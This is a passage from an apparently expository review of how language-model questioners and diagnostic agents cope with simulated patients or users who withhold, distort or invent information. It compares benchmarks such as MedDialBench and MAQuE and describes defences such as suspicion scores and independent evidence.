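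Li and colleagues could turn 48% of 157 selected failures into successes by removing a single reply, and the harmful replies were not especially recent. Some of these reversals may be due to chance, since the researchers tried removing every reply in turn and repeated runs did not always agree. Even so, the finding supports searching for the harmful exchange over using a rule such as "forget the last answer". In the free-conversation tests, Loci removes the suspect exchange from the assistant's view of the conversation as well as from its list of updates.

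### What the questioner must know

Loci needs a list of candidates that includes the target. If a language model writes the list during the search, it has to propose candidates that contradict the recorded answers, because only those can explain the failure. The strict filter in BED-LLM would reject these candidates.

The questioner also needs a signal that its guess was wrong. A player in Twenty Questions can reject a wrong guess at once, but a patient usually can't tell that a diagnosis is wrong, and the error may become apparent only when the treatment fails.

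A rejection can also mean that the user has changed their mind, which Loci does not allow for. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) found in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* that GPT 5.5's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 99.0% to 80.5% when the user added details, revised them and switched tasks, twice each. Revisions alone lowered it only to 97.0%, so models can handle a change the user announces. An unannounced change would make Loci search for a mistake among answers that were true when the user gave them.

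It is also unclear whether a questioner needs a separate repair step. A questioner that used soft updating from the start would never delete the target, and after a rejected guess it could continue with the beliefs that Loci calculates. Morosini and colleagues do not include one in their comparisons.

### An answerer who confirms a false answer

The tests assume that every check gives the correct result. This is reasonable if the questioner misread a truthful answer, but not if the answerer believes the false answer or is lying.

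In the example with four candidates, suppose the answerer insists that the lemon is a bird. The questioner checks "a bird", is told it is correct and treats it as certain, which rules out the lemon and the cherry. All the belief moves to the duck, so the score for "doesn't swim" rises to 100%. The questioner removes that true answer, names the duck and is wrong again. It has now rejected both birds and ruled out both fruits, so no candidates remain.

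If the questioner had removed "a bird" without checking it, the lemon would have stayed in the search, but any further questions would still have gone to the same answerer. With only two birds on the list, one more wrong guess reveals the contradiction. With 200, the questioner could discard one true answer after another and guess many more birds before it had reason to doubt the answer it had checked.

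## Diagnosis with simulated patients who withhold or invent symptoms

A patient who has invented a symptom may well confirm it when the doctor checks, so asking again offers little protection. In April 2026, Luo and colleagues measured how much such patients harm diagnosis. In their benchmark, MedDialBench, one language model plays a patient from a script and another plays the doctor. Luo and colleagues cite research in which 60% to 81% of patients admitted keeping relevant information from clinicians, and exaggerated or invented symptoms appeared in 15% to 50% of assessments, depending on the setting.

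### Seventeen kinds of patient

Luo and colleagues took 107 cases from practical examinations for medical students and used GPT-5.2 to turn each one into 8 to 16 facts that a patient could plausibly know, such as when a symptom began or which medicines the patient takes. They kept the 85 cases that at least one of the tested models diagnosed correctly with a cooperative patient. The models were GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen 3.5 Plus, all less capable than the leading models of December 2026. Only Gemini ran with its reasoning mode on.

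The scripts interfere with the patient's information in three ways:

- Polluted information is false or distorted. One patient has neuroleptic malignant syndrome, a dangerous reaction to antipsychotic drugs that causes fever, rigidity and confusion. The patient invents a pounding headache and a neck that hurts on looking down, which together with the fever suggest meningitis.
- Missing information is true but hidden. A patient with haemophilia conceals bruising, swollen joints and a family history of the disease. The doctors diagnose bleeding after a tooth extraction, a sensible reading of the little they have heard.
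- Unclear expression leaves the facts alone. The patient rambles or answers a different question from the one the doctor asked.

The simulated patients vary in five aspects of behaviour, each at a moderate and an extreme level, which gives ten kinds of difficult patient. There is also a cooperative patient and six patients who each combine two extreme behaviours, for a total of 17. Each patient is paired with each of 85 cases and five doctors, giving 7,225 conversations. The patient opens with only the main complaint. The doctor then has up to 20 turns to ask questions, and gives a diagnosis in response to a separate prompt.

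The table gives the percentage of cases that each model diagnosed correctly.

| Doctor | Cooperative patient | Incoherent | Withholding | Fabricating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.6 | 92.9 | 76.5 | 60.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.4 | 81.2 | 74.1 | 63.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.6 | 82.4 | 68.2 | 55.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 74.1 | 72.9 | 62.4 | 54.1 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 69.4 | 76.5 | 63.5 | 49.4 |
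| Average | 78.8 | 81.2 | 68.9 | 56.5 |

Fabrication lowered every model's score by between 18.8 and 30.6 percentage points, 1.7 to 3.4 times as much as withholding did for the same model. It was the only behaviour with a statistically significant effect on all five models. Incoherent speech did not lower scores on average, and three models did slightly better with it. Incoherent patients talked more, so the models heard as many of the facts as before or a few more.

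Invention stands out in these figures, which support a narrower conclusion than the contrast Luo and colleagues draw between polluted and missing information. A patient who flatly denies true findings also pollutes the doctor's information, yet denial lowered scores by 10.3 points on average, about the same as the 9.9 points for withholding. Occasional contradictions lowered them by only 3.1. Luo and colleagues' explanation is that denial mostly removes information, whereas an invented history gives the doctor a coherent story about a different disease.

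### Whether more questions help

With fabricating patients, the share of true facts that the doctors heard fell by only 6 percentage points, while accuracy fell by 22.4 points. With withholding patients, the share fell by about 8 points and accuracy by 9.9. The doctors with fabricating patients heard nearly as much of the truth as usual, but they also heard falsehoods. This is good evidence that fabricating and withholding reduce accuracy in different ways.

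Luo and colleagues conclude that thorough questioning recovers withheld facts but can't make up for invented ones. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek asked the most, using about 18 turns with a cooperative patient, while Claude and Gemini used 9 to 11. When the patient was both withholding and domineering, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek lost 12 to 14 points of coverage, and Claude and Gemini lost 16 to 18. When the patient invented facts, the false information misled each model in 22% to 32% of cases, however many questions it asked.

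The accuracy figures do not show the same pattern. When patients invented symptoms, the two thorough models lost an average of 19.4 points and the two quick ones lost 26.5. When patients withheld symptoms, the losses were closer, at 10.0 and 11.8 points. If anything, thorough questioning went with better resistance to invented symptoms. But the models differ in many other ways, and Gemini had the highest accuracy to begin with, so it could lose the most. A fair test would have the same model ask ten questions in one run and twenty in another, but the study did not include one.

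The scripts also partly determine whether questioning works. In the positional vertigo case, the withholding patient hides nine of fifteen facts and is scripted to reveal them once the doctor asks directly, explains why they matter and offers reassurance. Persistent questioning therefore recovers these facts by design. With an invented headache, there is no hidden truth for questioning to recover, unless the patient is scripted to retract the claim.

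Some questions did lead to the right diagnosis despite a fabricated story. The patient with the drug reaction, who denied true findings and invented symptoms, persuaded four of the five doctors that the illness was meningitis. Claude asked about medicines, learned that the patient was taking the antipsychotic haloperidol, and diagnosed the reaction correctly. Gemini and GPT-5.4 never asked about medicines. Further questions about the headache would have brought more false detail, but the script had not falsified the answers about medicines. One case can't establish a strategy, but it suggests that a doctor should take the standard history even when the first symptoms seem to point clearly to one disease.

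### Behaviours in combination

To see whether two behaviours are worse together than their separate effects imply, Luo and colleagues compare the observed accuracy with an expected figure. The ratio is

O/E = (accuracy with both × baseline accuracy) / (accuracy with the first × accuracy with the second).

On average, accuracy falls from a baseline of 78.8% to 68.9% with withholding (87% of the baseline) and to 56.5% with fabrication (72%). If the two effects were independent, together they would leave about 63% of the baseline, an accuracy of 49.4%. The observed accuracy was 40.2%, or 0.81 times the 49.4% expected.

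In the vertigo case, for example, all five models gave the correct diagnosis when the patient only fabricated or only withheld information, but four diagnosed a transient ischaemic attack when the patient did both. The patient who only fabricates first says that the attack lasted 10 to 15 minutes, then later agrees that it was closer to three. The patient who does both never makes that correction or mentions that the attack began with a change of position. The fifth model, Qwen, got it right by asking whether the dizziness had started just after a head movement, such as rolling over in bed.

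Fabrication with incoherent speech gave a ratio of 0.70, and fabrication with denial gave 0.78. The three pairs without fabrication ranged from 0.97 to 1.09, close to the value of 1 expected if the effects were independent. These figures are averages, and the models differed widely. For fabrication with withholding, Claude's ratio works out at 0.61 and Gemini's at slightly more than 1, although Luo and colleagues describe the fabricating pairs as consistently below 1.

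They also looked at cases that a model had solved with the cooperative patient and with each of two behaviours separately. When the patient showed both behaviours, the model failed 35% to 44% of these cases if one of the behaviours was fabrication, and 11% to 16% if neither was. Some failures in both groups must be due to chance, because each model held only one conversation per case and setting and might not have solved the same case again under the same conditions.

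### Could any doctor have done better?

The fabricating column measures gullibility only if a better doctor would have found the truth, which is not always possible. If a patient with vertigo gave exactly the answers that a patient with a transient ischaemic attack would give, no doctor could tell the two apart by asking, just as no questioner can separate two targets that fit the same answers.

Luo and colleagues report no results for human doctors and no estimate of the best achievable accuracy, so we don't know how many of the scripts are impossible to diagnose. GPT-5.4 correctly diagnosed 54 of the 85 fabricating patients, so unless some of those diagnoses were lucky, at most 31 cases were impossible. For patients who both fabricated and denied, the best model correctly diagnosed 34, so up to 51 cases may have been impossible.

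The gap between the best and worst models narrowed from 21.2 points with cooperative patients to 14.1 with fabricating ones. Luo and colleagues take this as a sign that resistance to false information has little to do with diagnostic skill. But the gap would also narrow if some of the fabricating patients' cases were impossible to diagnose, because strong and weak models would both fail them. Counting the cases that all five models failed would help to separate the two explanations, and having physicians question the same simulated patients would help more.

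*Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* (Zuo, Wan and Wang, 2026) comes closer to isolating avoidable errors. Its simulated patients insist on a wrong diagnosis, stressing whatever supports it and playing down the rest, but they don't invent or leave out any facts. Each model held a three-round conversation about each of 1,273 multiple-choice questions from a medical licensing examination, then picked one of four answers. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 82.3% with an even-handed patient to 73.8% with an insistent one, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's fell from 64.0% to 25.0%, no better than guessing.

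The insistent patients still gave enough information for a correct diagnosis. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, scored 85.1% with them and 87.2% with the even-handed patients, so most of the loss in the weaker models was avoidable. This result does not extend to patients who invent symptoms, because these patients pushed an opinion without changing the symptoms they reported. Zuo and colleagues also found that between 47% and 81% of the wrong answers matched the patient's favoured diagnosis, compared with the third expected from random errors. But they had chosen that diagnosis as the most plausible of the wrong options, so models might have picked it in more than a third of their errors even without the patient's insistence.

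### The patient, the judge and the sample

MedDialBench used Claude Opus 4.5 to play every patient because it carried out all nine scripted behaviours in a small trial, compared with six for Qwen3-Max, five for Gemini 3 Pro and two for GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1 came across as a cooperative but slightly reserved patient. The measured harm from fabrication therefore depends on using a model that can play the patient very well. In a later check of 100 conversations, Claude Opus 4.5 fully followed its instructions in 94% of those that called for difficult behaviour, and it never showed a behaviour it had been told to leave out.

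The simulated patients kept the same behaviour throughout, which is useful in an experiment, but real patients vary. They make things up in one answer and not the next, or give up a false story when they realise how serious the illness might be.

The scripts also don't separate the categories cleanly. In the fabricating script that Luo and colleagues print for the vertigo case, the patient changes their account of vomiting, of how long the attack lasted and of how they feel now, but doesn't invent a disease. Luo and colleagues say that persistent questions can resolve these contradictions. The patient with the drug reaction, however, made up symptoms entirely. In the trial, the withholding patient at first denied sensitive facts and admitted them later, and a false denial is a lie as well as an omission. The averages for "fabricating" and "withholding" therefore combine behaviours that a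 questioner would have to handle differently.

Qwen3-Max judged whether each diagnosis matched the true one. On 220 cases, it agreed closely with a second model, Gemini 3 Pro (kappa 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance), so the accuracy figures are fairly reliable. Agreement was much lower on whether false information had caused an error (kappa 0.47). The claim that fabrication misled thorough and quick models equally often depends on these less reliable judgments.

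With 85 cases, each case is worth 1.2 percentage points. GPT-5.4's lead over Gemini with fabricating patients is three cases, which could easily be chance. The overall drop in accuracy is better supported, since all five models showed it and the smallest loss was 16 cases. The baseline scores may be slightly too high. Cases stayed in the benchmark because some model had solved them with a cooperative patient, and if the same conversations supplied the baseline scores, those scores include some lucky successes.

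### Patients who are merely realistic

Most patients do not try to mislead. In *The Dialogue That Heals*, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2025) made a simulated patient more realistic one step at a time. Their MAQuE benchmark has 3,000 simulated patients across 21 medical specialties. GPT-4o-Mini, a small model from 2024, questioned them for up to ten rounds and then gave a diagnosis.

| Patient | Correct diagnoses | Share of the facts that the doctor obtained |
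|---|---|---|
| Answers plainly | 57.6% | 51.3% |
| Also reveals at most three facts per reply | 56.8% | 43.8% |
| Also uses vague, everyday language | 52.0% | 39.7% |
| Also forgets, misunderstands or answers emotionally | 51.4% | 39.5% |

Limiting each reply to three facts removed a good deal of information but hardly affected the diagnosis. Vague language reduced accuracy most, which seems to conflict with MedDialBench, where incoherence did no harm. This is perhaps because the incoherent patients in MedDialBench still conveyed all their facts, while the doctor in MAQuE obtained fewer. The doctor in MAQuE was also a much weaker model with half as many turns. Gong and colleagues always added the behaviours in this order, so the last row shows only the effect of adding faulty memory and emotion to the rest. The resulting errors favour no particular disease, and they lowered accuracy by 0.6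 points.

Unlike MedDialBench, MAQuE reports diagnostic accuracy with full information, at least when that information is truthful. In a separate comparison, other models asked the questions and GPT-5 made every diagnosis. GPT-5 was right in 40.4% of cases when it saw only the main complaint, 69.2% when it used the information gathered by GPT-4o, the best questioner, and 85.2% when it saw the patient's full profile. About 16 points were therefore lost because the doctor did not have all the facts, and another 15 were lost even with them. Without a similar full-information figure for fabricated histories, nobody can divide the losses they cause in the same way.

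Having to question a simulated patient also lowers diagnostic accuracy in ordinary interviews. Zhan, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Evidence-Seeking and Diagnostic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested 15 models on 468 cases and found a drop of 12.75%.

Part of the problem is that models answer too early. In *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models true facts about 1,035 cases, one piece at a time, and told them to wait until they had enough information to answer. More than half of the first answers came within the first two turns. On one set of 600 cases, GPT-5-mini was right 95.5% of the time when it saw everything at once. When it got the facts piece by piece, its first answer was right 76.5% of the time and its final answer 94.8%. It corrected a wrong first answer in 20.0% of cases and abandoned a right one in 1.7%.

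That recovery depended on true evidence continuing to arrive, which a doctor can't count on with a patient who invents symptoms. Fang and colleagues propose waiting until all the evidence is in before asking for a diagnosis, which raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy to 95.0% on the same cases. MedDialBench already asks for the diagnosis in a separate step, but the fabricated stories still misled its doctors.

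### Noticing a contradiction

A doctor can detect some false statements from the conversation alone. For example, a doctor asks whether a baby has had any new foods, and the parent mentions a little millet porridge but then says the baby has had only milk so far. One of these statements is wrong, and the doctor only needs to ask which. In *Beyond Idealized Patients*, Li, Jie and colleagues (2026) collected 692 conversations, some real and some role-played, in which the patient contradicts an earlier statement, asserts a medical falsehood, proposes a diagnosis or refuses care. They cut each conversation off at that point and had models write the doctor's next reply.

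All the models had trouble with contradictions. They typically accepted one of the two conflicting statements and carried on. When Li and colleagues let 189 of the failed conversations continue, the models rarely corrected themselves. Stronger models failed less often. Based on GPT-4o's labels, Llama 3.1 8B gave a faulty reply in 95 of the conversations and GPT-5 in three. These counts are approximate because the labels agreed with human reviewers only about 78% of the time.

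In a separate test, the researchers inserted 50 abnormal measurements into conversations, modeled on a real example in which a patient called a blood sugar of 800 "under control". Llama 3.3 70B let 35 of them pass, Claude Sonnet 4.5 nine and Gemini 2.5 Flash two. A measurement that contradicts the patient's own account is a useful warning if the model compares the two.

Warning the models about mistakes also led them to correct patients unnecessarily. An instruction that named the four mistakes cut Claude Sonnet 4.5's faulty replies from 14 to five, but it raised the number of unnecessary corrections in 352 ordinary conversations from none to 23. It prevented a mistake in about 1.3% of the difficult conversations and caused one in 6.5% of the ordinary ones. Missing a contradiction may do more harm than correcting a patient needlessly, but ordinary conversations are far more common.

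Checking for contradictions works on careless liars and confused patients, but it can't expose a consistent fabricated story. Occasional contradictions lowered the doctors' scores in MedDialBench by only 3.1 points, which suggests that such patients are the easier cases.

### Questioners that keep track of doubt

*Honesty-Aware Multi-Agent Framework for High-Fidelity Synthetic Data Generation* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an interviewer for simulated psychiatric patients, who may be frank, conceal symptoms or exaggerate them. The interviewer keeps a suspicion score between 0 and 1, and when the score passes a threshold, it asks further questions to cross-check the patient's statements. With this interviewer, the system identified the right condition in 86.8% of cases, compared with 79.9% with an interviewer that read through a fixed list of questions. Accuracy in judging the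 condition's severity rose from 50.3% to 76.2%.

The gain in severity is large, and it makes sense that exaggeration would affect severity most. But the fixed-list interviewer also lacked the reasoning step and couldn't adapt its questions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of suspicion. The simulated patients were also easier to catch than a practised liar, because Zhang and colleagues designed them to become evasive and contradict themselves under stress, which are the signs an interviewer would look for.

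The technical troubleshooting system in *LLM-as-an-Investigator* (Marozzo and Liò, 2026) handles misleading accounts by separating what a user has observed ("The pump hums but doesn't start") from what the user believes ("I think the non-return valve is faulty"). It adds the user's conjecture to its list of possible causes but does not count it as evidence.

One part of the system interviews the user and forms its own diagnosis. A second part keeps a weighted list of causes, and a third looks for an observation that would count against the leading cause. For example, if the first part diagnoses a faulty pressure switch in the pump and the second a worn starting capacitor, the system asks whether the motor hums or stays silent when it fails to start. A hum would show that power is reaching the motor, which makes a faulty switch less likely. The second part can overrule the first only by citing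 an observation from the conversation that favours its own diagnosis, and a separate step must verify the citation.

The system scored 79.2 out of 100 for how close its diagnoses were to the correct ones on 100 solved cases from technical forums, with Gemini 3.8 Flash doing the reasoning. A simpler prompt that also reasoned and asked questions scored 72.8. The system asked 5.2 questions on average and the simpler prompt 3.7, so a little of the advantage may come from the extra questions. Without the search for contrary observations, the system's score fell to 74.0.

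Marozzo and Liò then added a plausible but wrong conjecture to the user's description in ten cases. The average score fell from 80.0 to 76.0, and the system adopted the suggested cause in two cases. With only ten cases and no other system for comparison, the test can't show that separating conjecture from observation kept the loss small.

More importantly, the simulated users reported their observations truthfully. A user who invented the hum would be giving the system the kind of evidence it accepts. The rule that a single observation may at most double the weight of one cause relative to another would limit the effect of each invented observation, but five that all point to the capacitor could still favour it by 32 to 1.

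In *MoBayes* (Kesmen, Elhassan and colleagues, 2026), the language model only words the questions and translates the replies, while a separate program calculates the probability of each disease. The program gives "I think I had a fever" less weight than a definite yes, and it declines to make a diagnosis if no disease reaches a set probability. Kesmen and colleagues report that the system still outperforms language models working alone when patients communicate badly. The patients in that test differ in personality, command of the language, memory and state of mind. The system has a similar problem, however, because it would give full weight to an invented symptom if the patient sounded sure.

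Zuo and colleagues split the work more simply: one model talks to the patient, and o1-mini reads the transcript and makes the diagnosis. With insistent patients, this raised accuracy from 25.0% to 63.7% when GPT-3.5 Turbo held the conversation, but with GPT-4o accuracy went from 73.8% to 72.8%. Much of the benefit probably comes from o1-mini being better at diagnosis, since the split also helped with even-handed patients. The best of three warning prompts raised accuracy by only 2.5 to 5.5 points.

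### Evidence that does not come from the patient

Game of Thought shortened the search for the hardest disease to identify, but it assumes that every answer is true. All the other defences described so far also rely on evidence from the patient. Luo and colleagues therefore recommend checking the patient's account against physical examinations, laboratory results or medical records.

A check such as a blood test has to outweigh the invented symptoms, and whether it does depends on how the program counts them. Suppose a patient invents three symptoms, each four times as common in meningitis as in the true illness. A program that treats the symptoms as independent, as MoBayes does, multiplies the three factors and gets odds of 64 to 1 for meningitis. A blood result that is 20 times as common in the true illness then leaves meningitis ahead by about 3 to 1. If the program instead treated the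 three symptoms as a single report from one doubtful source, with a combined factor of 4, the same blood result would put the true illness ahead by 5 to 1.

Models also need to wait for the rest of the evidence before making a diagnosis. When Fang and colleagues placed laboratory results at the second of ten turns, GPT-5-mini gave its first answer at once in 75.0% of cases, despite instructions to wait. When the results came last, the figure was 8.3%. Early answers were wrong most often for diseases that laboratory tests do little to identify. A doctor could therefore order a test to check a patient's story and then read too much into the result.

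MedDialBench excludes examinations and laboratory tests, so it is unknown how many of its failures an independent test would have reversed. In the vertigo case, Qwen asked about head movements and then used a positional manoeuvre, the standard physical test for the condition, and the manoeuvre brought on the dizziness. Because the benchmark contains no examination results, that finding can only have come from the model playing the patient.
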